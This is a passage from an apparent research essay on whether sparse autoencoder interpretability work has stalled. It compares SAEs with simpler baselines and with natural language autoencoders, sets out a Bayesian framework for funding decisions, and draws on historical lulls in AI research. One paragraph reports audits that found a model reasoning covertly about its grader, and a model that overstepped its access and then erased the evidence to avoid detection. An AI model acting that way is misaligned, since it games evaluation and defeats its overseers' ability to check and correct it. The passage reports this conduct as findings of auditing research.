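SAEs most clearly beat simpler methods in the headline study mentioned earlier, by Movva and colleagues (2025). *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their method in three steps. First, an SAE converts each text's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, into a few active latents. Then a statistical method, such as LASSO (regression that sets most weights to zero), picks the latents that best predict an outcome like the number of clicks. Finally, a language model compares texts where a chosen latent is strongly active with texts where it is off, and describes the difference. This gives a hypothesis, for example that headlines containing a certain concept get more clicks.

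Movva and colleagues compared this with asking a language model for hypotheses, with topic models and with counts of short phrases. They also ran their own method without the SAE, picking numbers directly from the embeddings, which is especially informative because nothing else changed. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any alternative, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

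A significant hypothesis can still be misleading. For example, headlines about protests might get more clicks only because protests happen on busy news days. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* lets researchers specify other variables to account for when they choose the latents.

Peng and colleagues already knew of this success when they made their argument, and Movva is a joint first author of their paper, so later uses by other people are a better test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs to describe text for social science. It cites three papers that propose or apply SAEs as hypothesis generators, but Movva or Peng is the first author of two, so the method had not yet spread far.

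These studies use the SAE to analyse text, so their findings are about headlines or speeches, not the inner workings of an AI system. Some uses are closer to alignment. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of different language models and suggests, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for more context than GPT-5 does. Peng and colleagues also describe a study of the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. It found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A company would want to know that before training on the ratings. A strong language model might also find such patterns by reading a sample of the answers, so these uses need the same kind of comparison that Movva and colleagues made.

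### Steering a model's language

SAEs continued to do badly at steering towards known concepts. *CLaS-Bench*, by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), tests whether a method can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the averages over 32 languages:

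| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means, raw activations | 84.5 |
| LAPE, which edits neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference in means, SAE latents | 42.3 |
| LDA, another way of finding a direction | 23.6 |
| PCA, another way of finding a direction | 15.1 |

The same simple calculation scored twice as high on raw activations as on SAE latents. Editing individual neurons also did far better than using the SAE, even though researchers developed SAEs because neurons were hard to interpret.

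Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to the SAE. The raw-activation score comes from layer 20 and the SAE score from layer 25. SAEs were available for only five layers, including layer 20, and the SAE method might have done better at a layer that had none. The benchmark paper is also inconsistent about how strongly the SAE version should steer. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction of the activations don't explain the gap, because the researchers added the lost part back after each edit. The SAE's disadvantage is probably real, but this comparison doesn't establish that SAEs are half as good in general.

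In AxBench, prompting steered much better than difference in means, whereas here the order is reversed. So the best simple method depends on the task, but SAEs did worse than both methods on both benchmarks.

Average scores can also hide failures on individual inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) points out that the same edit can work on one input and fail or cause side effects on a similar one. It concludes that SAE steering isn't yet reliable enough for debugging a model.

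Some results are more favourable to SAEs. In a 2025 paper cited by Peng and colleagues, Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs steer well if one selects the right latents. Wang and colleagues read that paper as evidence that SAEs may be competitive with supervised methods. If so, better selection lets SAEs match the alternatives, but that is still not a reason to train one just for steering.

### Why studies of usefulness disagree

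Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from their 138 studies that usefulness depends on the goal, the representation, the baseline, the supervision and how people intervene. Their examples show how much each of these can change a result.

LangSAE (2026) removes the signal for a language so that a search engine can match a query in one language with a document in another. A steering method needs to strengthen that signal, so success at either task is weak evidence about the other.

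A different team named Li and colleagues (2026) showed how much the baseline matters. They amplified a group of SAE latents to help Gemma 2 2B classify the sentiment of film reviews, using four different prompts. The scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy out of 100:

| Prompt | Without the SAE edit | With the SAE edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.29 | 82.48 | 37.19 |
| 2 | 68.53 | 83.52 | 14.99 |
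| 3 | 80.33 | 86.61 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 86.43 | 89.39 | 2.96 |

A paper that tested only the first prompt could have reported a 37-point gain from the SAE edit. But switching from the first prompt to the fourth, without an SAE, gains 41 points. The edit still adds about 3 points to the best prompt, but most of its apparent benefit could have been achieved by changing the prompt.

Supervision can also inflate results. LatDefuse (2026) repairs answers that a model got wrong because of distracting documents. It adjusts the SAE latents until the model produces the right answer, which must be known in advance. This shows that adjusting the latents can correct the error, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't apply the method.

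Better results can also come from a part of the system other than the SAE. One unlearning method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (2025), checks whether an input concerns the forbidden subject and edits the activations only if it does. This avoids needless damage on unrelated inputs, but the same check might help a method without an SAE just as much. To find out, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose testing different dictionaries while keeping the rules for choosing latents and deciding when to intervene the same, and comparing them with probes and directions that use no SAE.

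The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned supervised probe to predict something known, and trying directions in the raw activations before using an SAE to control a model. For a question about one specific computation, neurons or attention heads may be the better unit. The survey considers the case for an SAE stronger when people can reuse its latents for many questions, when it makes discovery possible, or when someone has shown that it is more precise or needs fewer resources. This is close to Peng and colleagues' distinction, but it is based on a comparison of a much larger set of studies.

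### New designs and the original hope

Researchers kept proposing new designs. Besides the variants described earlier, the survey lists SAEs whose latents can be negative as well as positive, SAEs that build latents by combining smaller parts, and SAEs in which a specific latent can be active only if a more general one is. Most of these still use a dictionary of directions.

Other proposals change what the dictionary is supposed to contain. Some concepts, such as the days of the week or shades of a colour, may need several dimensions or lie along a curve. If many concepts are like this, a dictionary with one direction per concept was the wrong thing to look for. This work is more than a small adjustment, but it replaces the original goal rather than making progress toward it.

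Results on artificial data also show that feature recovery can depend heavily on how many latents an SAE keeps for each input. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in the GBA experiments described earlier, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features when it kept 20 latents per input, but only 24.2% when it kept 30. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, and a researcher who happened to choose it would have trouble proving that it was right.

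Researchers also may not need SAEs to get readable units. The survey cites Ye and colleagues (2025), who argue that certain existing components of a model are nearly as interpretable as SAE latents, and Arora and colleagues (2026), who argue that a model's circuits are already sparse when described in terms of neurons.

### Models that describe activations in words

Some researchers have tried to do without the dictionary by training a language model to describe activations directly. For LatentQA, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this approach to models meant to answer any question about activations, including activations from fine-tuned models not used in their training. Adam Karvonen, who led the work on SAEBench, also worked on this project.

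*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method at Anthropic that is closer to an SAE. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses activations and reconstructs them, but the compressed form is English text. One language model turns an activation into a description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards them when the copy is close to the original. Because the compressed form is already in English, nobody has to work out afterwards what thousands of latents mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the motivation, saying that SAEs had taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author of the NLA paper, had also led the study that found SAE probes had no advantage over baselines.

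NLAs have already found some problems of the kind that Peng and colleagues hoped SAEs would find. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) say in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs are commonly used to audit models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence, and the NLA's text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that before a fine-tuned model wrote anything, NLAs could reveal what it had been fine-tuned to do.

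In the earlier audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did no better than a simple subtraction of activations. The cases from 2026 show that auditors looking for something unexpected now have another option in NLAs, though these cases don't show that NLAs would have beaten SAEs on the same problems.

The new method has the same trouble with reconstruction as a proxy that SAEs had. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, but a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA that started training with deliberately implausible descriptions ended up reconstructing activations nearly as well as ordinary NLAs, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that even ordinary NLAs make false claims about the text the model is reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training.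 When Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps, all their scores improved over the first 100, but after that some fell while reconstruction kept improving.

Simple baselines have also matched or beaten natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It did better when it read the NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either by reading only the text. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues of whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that use activations, including NLAs, predicted this no better than a method that used only the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early system of this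 type whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Such methods are hard to test partly because an activation carries a lot of information about the surrounding text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a model can reconstruct that text from the activation and then answer from the text alone. The answer may be correct without revealing anything about what the audited model was computing.

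Direct comparisons with SAEs would be more useful than lists of advantages. *From Correlation to Cause* credits NLAs with properties that SAEs lack, including the ability to reveal concepts nobody anticipated because their training needs no labels, but SAE training needs no labels either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) and similar papers describe a real difference, which is that NLAs use ordinary English where SAEs use a learned dictionary. This makes the output easier to read but also makes false claims easier to believe. In their main experiments, Bazzani and Mossing compare versions of NLAs with one another. A better test would give several teams the same unknown problem, with an SAE for some, an NLA for others and only transcripts and training data for the rest.

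### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few new uses beat good baselines | Borne out | Of the main positive cases, only hypothesis generation has a clear measured win |
| Small design changes continue | Borne out | New variants kept appearing, along with a few larger changes |
| The original hope does not recover | Borne out | Recovery still depends on unknown settings, and some researchers have changed the target |
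| SAEs discover unknown concepts in text | Borne out | They beat several alternatives, though much of the evidence comes from one group |
| SAEs discover unknown problems in AI models | Undecided | There are real successes, but simpler methods also worked or nobody measured them |

The score for new uses is the least certain of the three that favour saturation, because "few" is vague and many of the 138 studies report some gain. The score would change if several of those gains remained when compared with well-tuned baselines that had the same information. The continued small design changes are almost no evidence either way, since researchers make small changes to productive methods too.

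The original hope has not recovered, which is more informative, but this doesn't show that returns have fallen, because they may never have been high. If the agenda's purpose is to make AI safer, the success with text doesn't refute saturation, although it does refute the stronger claim that SAEs are useless.

No prediction was clearly wrong, partly because the predictions were too easy. A riskier prediction would specify the task, the baseline and the margin in advance. For example, someone who thinks SAEs are good for auditing could predict that teams with an SAE will find a hidden problem at least 20 percentage points more often than equally skilled teams with only the training data, the transcripts and differences in average activations.

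## Combining the signs and deciding what to do

No single sign is enough to tell whether an agenda is saturated, but a funder still has to decide what to fund next year. The funder therefore has to combine the signs into one probability of saturation, then work out how high that probability must be to justify no longer funding the agenda.

For this decision, we can group agendas that never had real returns with saturated ones, since the next researcher-year adds little in either case. Any other agenda counts as live.

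### Combining evidence without double counting

A sign's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it if the agenda is saturated, divided by the chance of seeing it if the agenda is live. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. For illustration, suppose the prior odds of saturation are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, and the likelihood ratios are 1.5 for redundant papers, 3 for failing metrics and 3 for negative results.

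odds = 1/3 × 1.5 × 3 × 3 = 4.5

probability = 4.5 / (1 + 4.5) = 0.82

This is correct only if seeing one sign doesn't make the others more likely, either among saturated agendas or among live ones. Failing metrics and negative results probably don't meet that condition. Researchers who choose designs with a bad metric will end up with worse tools, which then lose to baselines. One study can also supply both signs. Kantamneni and colleagues used one collection of datasets to show both that newer SAEs were not clearly better at probing and that SAE probes had no advantage over baselines.

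Imagine 100 saturated agendas and 100 live ones:

| | Saturated | Live | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics fail | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Negative results | 72 | 24 | 3 |
| Both | 54 | 12 | 4.5 |

Each sign has a ratio of 3 by itself, but the two together have a ratio of 4.5 instead of 9. Negative results turn up in 90% of the saturated agendas with failing metrics (54 of 60), and in 60% of the live ones with failing metrics (12 of 20). So for someone who already knows that the metrics fail, the negative results have a ratio of only 1.5:

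odds = 1/3 × 1.5 × 3 × 1.5 = 2.25

probability = 2.25 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.69

The practical rule is to consider the signs one at a time and ask how surprising each would be to someone who already knew the earlier ones. This accounts for overlap between different kinds of results, which the correction for correlated studies doesn't cover because it applies to results of the same kind.

Google DeepMind's move should be treated the same way, because Smith and colleagues attributed it to both their own negative result and those published by other teams. With the earlier estimates for such a group, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the probability only from 0.69 to 0.72.

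The same calculation should include successes, with likelihood ratios below 1. A ratio of 0.8 for the successes known by March 2025 would lower the probability of saturation from 0.72 to 0.67. The right ratio depends on the agenda's purpose, since finding patterns in headlines is only weak evidence about whether SAEs make AI safer.

The ratio of 3 for failing metrics may also be too high for SAEs, because an unsaturated agenda can have bad metrics too. If the ratio were 1.5 and the other inputs stayed the same, the probability of saturation would fall from 0.69 to 0.53.

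### How sure to be before leaving

Let p be the probability that the agenda is saturated, A the loss from staying in a saturated agenda and B the loss from leaving a live one. The expected loss is p × A from staying and (1 − p) × B from leaving. Leaving is better when

p × A > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (A + B)

If A is 1 and B is 3, the threshold is 0.75. At a probability of 0.82, the expected loss is 0.82 for staying and 0.55 for leaving, so it is better to leave. Counting the overlap correctly lowers the probability to 0.69, where the losses are 0.69 and 0.92, so it is better to stay.

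A small change in the prior can reverse it again. With prior odds of 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 3, the corrected probability is 0.77, just above the threshold. A funder this close to the threshold should try to improve the estimates, or choose an option between staying and leaving.

A and B are each the difference between the two agendas' returns. In the first section's example, the saturated agenda yields 0.16 units per researcher-year and the alternative yields 0.3, so A is 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14. If the agenda were live and still yielded its original 0.8, B would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5 / (0.14 + 0.5), or about 0.78.

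B also depends on who is leaving. If fifty other groups remain, they will probably find most of what the departing group would have found, and that group can return when they do. But if the last group that maintains the code and trains students leaves a live agenda, the field may lose years of progress. When B equals A, the threshold is only 0.5, so a probability of 0.69 is enough to leave. Two groups can therefore agree on the evidence and still make different choices. DeepMind left basic SAE research to many other researchers, so its B was probably small.

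If the alternative would beat the agenda even when the agenda is live, B is negative and the group should leave regardless of p. Similarly, one of the reasons DeepMind gave in December 2025 was that newer models offered better problems to work on.

### What the signs showed at three dates

A diagnosis should use only what people could have known at the time. For SAEs, this is roughly what an attentive reader could have seen:

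| Sign | December 2024 | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant papers | Three designs with nearly the same encoder, but also Matryoshka | Little change | More variants, but also new kinds of dictionary |
| Negative results | One on unlearning and one on facts about geography | Four main studies of usefulness and two of completeness | SAEs do no better than a simple subtraction in an audit |
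| Failing metrics | Scattered warnings | Eight designs with no clear gain in probing, and similar doubts from SAEBench | Little change, as the main audits came in 2026 |
| Leading groups | Three large laboratories had scaled SAEs that year | DeepMind moves part of its effort | DeepMind drops the goal of understanding whole models but releases Gemma Scope 2 |
| Entrants | Papers in the wider field up from 13 to 27 | No new count | Papers in the wider field up to 100 |
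| Successes | A few, with baselines of varying quality | Hypothesis generation and the hidden-goal exercise | An early warning of emergent misalignment |

Redundancy was the first sign. By July 2024, the Gated and JumpReLU designs had nearly the same encoder, while the first of the four negative studies of usefulness didn't appear until October. But redundancy was also the weakest sign, and Matryoshka soon showed that the redundancy was limited to one problem. With the illustrative numbers, redundancy alone raises the probability of saturation from 25% to 33%, which is no reason to leave the agenda.

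Most of the change came in the first three months of 2025, when the metrics and the negative results began to point to saturation at almost the same time. DeepMind's move followed within weeks and mainly confirmed those signs. The number of papers was no use as a warning because it rose throughout.

Smith and colleagues found the shortage of successes more worrying than any single failure. Nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs, so one failure might only mean that a team had picked the wrong task. But they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases of SAEs beating a baseline. Most of the clear successes they knew of involved niche tasks with simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used for searching text). When they decided to move on, they already counted hypothesis generation, which later became the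 agenda's best success, among several "signs of life".

The dates in the table partly reflect when somebody ran the tests. Bricken and colleagues compared a trained model with a random one in 2023, and others could have repeated that check on larger models well before 2025. Most of the probing comparison was possible once Gemma Scope came out in July 2024. An agenda can therefore look healthy because nobody has tested it properly, so a funder who sees no bad signs should ask whether anyone has looked for them.

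### Choices between staying and leaving

Few groups have to make the all-or-nothing choice that the threshold implies. A funder can taper by cutting the least productive work first. For SAEs in 2025, that would have meant funding less work on new ways to choose the active latents, without cutting work on the structure of the dictionary. Tapering also provides evidence about the marginal return, which was low if cutting a third of the effort hardly changes the useful results.

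A second choice is to continue working, but only on known defects. Smith and colleagues recommended this, and the same post contains an example. Some latents in their JumpReLU SAEs were active on a large share of tokens and often seemed meaningless. The usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so it is the same for a pair in which one latent is active on 20% of tokens and the other never is as for a pair in which each is active on 10%. The team added a penalty on the square of each latent's frequency, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 for the uneven pair but only 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 for the even pair.

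This removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Interpretability stayed the same or improved when the team weighted each latent's score by how often the latent was active. The team identified a clear defect, its cause and a remedy, but their evidence of a benefit was still an interpretability score. The remedy would also need to improve performance on a downstream task to count as a return in the sense used here.

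Maintaining the tools takes much less work than trying to improve the method. When the DeepMind team needed SAEs for a chat model, fine-tuning existing ones on a little chat data worked about as well as training new ones from scratch. Old SAEs can also remain useful after people stop using the model they were trained on. The team suggested using the Gemma 2 SAEs to look for accidental clues in a dataset before training a different, larger model on it, because the aim is to examine the data.

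Another choice is to stay for now and pay for one decisive comparison. Suppose the probability of saturation is 0.69, with A = 1 and B = 3, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time whether or not the agenda is saturated. If the test says "saturated", the probability rises to 0.90 and the funder leaves. If it says "live", the probability falls to 0.36 and the funder stays. The funder can still go wrong in two ways:

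- The agenda is live but the test says "saturated": 0.31 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.18
- The agenda is saturated but the test says "live": 0.69 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.14

With the test, the expected loss is 0.32, compared with 0.69 for staying without a test. The test is therefore worth funding if it costs less than the difference, 0.37, which is about a third of what the funder would lose by staying in a saturated agenda.

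Few real comparisons are that clear. After their probes failed, Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the dictionary was missing directions that better training might add, or whether even a perfect SAE would have failed. A comparison can be decisive only if the people running it agree beforehand what each result would mean.

A group that leaves the agenda should state what results would make it return and set a date to check for them, because people who leave an agenda soon stop reading about it and may not notice when their conditions are met. DeepMind's conditions for returning were open to interpretation. A stricter condition would be that SAEs beat a well-tuned baseline by five percentage points on two safety tasks chosen by someone outside the agenda.

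### Neural networks after Minsky and Papert

Two of the three main American neural network groups had left the field by about 1966, according to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which drew on interviews with many of the people involved. That was about three years before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of the limits of simple neural networks that is often blamed for killing the field.

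They were stuck on a problem they understood well. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold t. It can't compute "exclusive or", which should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. For either input to turn it on alone, both weights must exceed t. It must stay off when neither input is on, so t can't be negative. It must also stay off when both are on, so the weights can't add up to more than t. But two weights greater than t add up to more than 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative, so no weights will work.

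An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem by suppressing the output when both inputs are on. J. K. Hawkins wrote in a 1961 review that networks with such intermediate layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general rule for training them.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to find a rule for training networks with several layers and failed. Around 1965, Widrow turned to antennas that could tune out interference, where the group's rule for training a single layer worked very well. Other engineers later used the same rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. At the Stanford Research Institute, money was running out too, and Charles Rosen recalled that it "was getting harder to do a little more each time", which describes a falling marginal return. His group went on to build a well-known mobile robot, Shakey. Frank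 Rosenblatt, who had invented the perceptron, continued his research until his death in 1971 but could not get funding for the large machines he wanted to build.

Minsky and Papert proved their results for networks with one layer of adjustable connections. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Part of their motive was to stop money and effort going to work they considered misguided. By 1970, few people were still working on perceptrons. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that year that no enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine typical and that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored.

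Olazaran argues that the technical results did not require rejecting the whole approach. He starts from a theory that social processes settle scientific controversies, so we should expect him to stress those processes. But his own interviews show that researchers had good reasons to leave, because nobody could train the networks that mattered.

In the mid-1980s, back-propagation made it possible to train networks with several layers. Computers had also become much cheaper and more powerful, and the rival approach of programming machines with symbols and rules was struggling with speech and pattern recognition. One study estimated that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Most of the newcomers arrived after the breakthrough, so counting them would have confirmed the revival but not predicted it.

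Widrow himself came back after hearing about a conference in Utah in 1986. When a speaker there mentioned Widrow's work from the 1960s, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself, because nobody in the room knew who he was.

### Machine translation after the ALPAC report

The United States government began funding machine translation in the 1950s, mainly to read Russian documents. In 1964, its sponsors set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that none would do so soon.

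There was strong evidence that raw machine translations were worse than human ones. In one test, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations. Correcting the output by hand improved it but took time. The Air Force's machine service took an average of 109 days per document, while outside translators usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words. The committee also found that there wasn't enough work for the existing translators.

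ALPAC's evidence about progress was much weaker. It printed recent output from four systems next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older translations were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that the 1954 system handled only a small set of selected sentences, whereas the later ones had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. Two of the four were still prototypes. Measuring returns at two dates requires the same task at both, and ALPAC's comparison made ten years of work look like a decline because the tasks differed.

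The committee probably also overstated the effort. It put spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at about $20 million, but Hutchins estimates that the agencies spent only $12–13 million on American research in machine translation itself. He still accepts that the quality was poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical. His main complaint is that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian. Businesses in other countries needed to translate other languages, so the agenda could be valuable to them even if it was worth little to the American government.

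As with neural networks, people had started leaving machine translation before the famous publication. Projects at Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Harvard's ended in 1964, and Georgetown's received no funding after 1963. Two members of the committee had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned. A few American projects survived the report, including one at the University of Texas that ended in 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

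Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes a revival in the 1980s, with new methods and systems in regular use. The goal had also changed. His *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* says that researchers after 1966 concentrated on systems that needed human help and on tools for translators, and later on translating email and web pages. Part of the recovery therefore came from looking for uses the technology could already serve.

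Researchers eventually applied neural networks to machine translation. Khanbayov and Kurban count 64 papers on neural machine translation at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in 2019, when the topic peaked there. Much of the attention has since shifted to general language models.

### Could anyone have told a lull from an end?

In both cases, the main signs agreed. There were strong negative results, leading groups had left and funding was disappearing. The signs were also accurate for the next few years, because someone using the methods and computers of 1966 would probably have made little progress. The mistake was to conclude that these approaches would never work.

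Three other questions would have been more useful. One is whether the negative results cover the versions of the method that people still hope to develop. Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several layers, and ALPAC's tests covered only the systems of its day.

It also helps to know whether a solution exists, even if nobody can reach it yet. Neural network researchers knew that networks with several layers could compute the functions they wanted, but they lacked a way to train them. Machine translation researchers had no such assurance. Victor Yngve, a leading researcher at MIT, told ALPAC he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that nobody could say when researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

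The third question is whether the obstacle depends on something other people are rapidly improving. *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* (Hutchins, 1995) recalls that the first researchers had too little computer memory, slow storage and no high-level programming languages, and that linguists could offer them little help with syntax or meaning. Computers were bound to improve whatever happened to machine translation, and Yngve expected this to make translation cheap if it became possible at all.

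But outside progress can also help an agenda's competitors. Digital electronics overtook analog computers in the mid-1960s, and analog computers never regained their lead.

We also know about these two cases because they revived. Many stalled agendas have a named obstacle and supporters who expect to overcome it soon. To find out how much the three questions help, someone would have to list the agendas that stalled in a given period, answer the questions using only what people knew then, and count how many recovered. Without that count, good answers should only modestly raise the probability of a lull.

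The signs would not show how long the lull will last, either. A neural network researcher who correctly diagnosed a lull in 1966 would still have had to wait about twenty years for it to end. Widrow probably did better by working on antennas and coming back. But the groups behind the revival drew on work by the few people who had continued through the 1970s, so the field would have lost a lot if everyone had made his choice. When most people have left, keeping a few researchers on the agenda can be very valuable, even if the expected return in the next year is low.

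The negative results on SAEs cover current designs, and cheaper computing will make larger dictionaries easier to train. But researchers knew that neural networks with several layers could do the job, and they have no similar knowledge about SAEs, because Smith and colleagues and others doubt that a model has a single set of true concepts to find. The case for a lull is therefore weaker than it was for neural networks, at least if the goal is a complete list of features.

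### When a diagnosis drives people away

Publishing a diagnosis of saturation can help make it true. If researchers believe an agenda is finished, they leave, results slow, and the slowdown seems to confirm their belief.

The National Academy of Sciences saw this danger before it published the ALPAC report. Reviewers feared that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well as for machine translation, according to a letter printed at the front. They asked the committee's chairman, John Pierce, for a separate statement, and he recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on research at four or five centres. In the main text, the committee also called it wise to press forward "in the name of science". But readers mostly remembered the verdict, and Hutchins writes that for years afterwards interest in machine translation was "almost shameful", and that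 the American government took about two decades to start correcting its position.

*Perceptrons* had a similar effect. Papert later said that other AI researchers had treated it as proof that neural networks were universally bad. Minsky said in 1981 that the book also put people off because he and Papert had solved all the easy problems before publishing and left nothing for students to do.

Neither publication can have caused the departures that came before it. They probably did more to discourage newcomers and prolong the lull. Someone judging an agenda several years after a famous negative verdict should therefore give little weight to a low number of new researchers, because even a mistaken verdict would have discouraged people from joining.

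Results per researcher are a better measure than total results. Suppose 100 researchers produce 20 useful results a year. A pessimistic report appears, half of them leave, and the rest produce 12. The total has fallen by 40%, which makes the agenda look worse, but results per researcher have risen from 0.20 to 0.24. Results per researcher can also fall after people leave, if the agenda depends on shared tools that a smaller group can't maintain, so a fall doesn't prove that the report was right.

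Another way to check the diagnosis is to look at places where it had less influence. Machine translation kept progressing in Europe and Japan while the United States neglected it, which suggests that American researchers could have made progress too. For SAEs, the closest equivalent is the work of groups that kept studying them after March 2025.

Keeping a diagnosis secret would do more harm than publishing it, since others would go on spending money and years on work that somebody had good reason to doubt. To limit the damage from publishing, whoever publishes one should say which method, purpose and period it covers, give a probability, and separate the claim that too many people work on the method from the claim that the method doesn't work. They should also say what result would change the diagnosis and when someone will check for it. Smith and colleagues did much of this, but gave no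 probability and no date for checking again.
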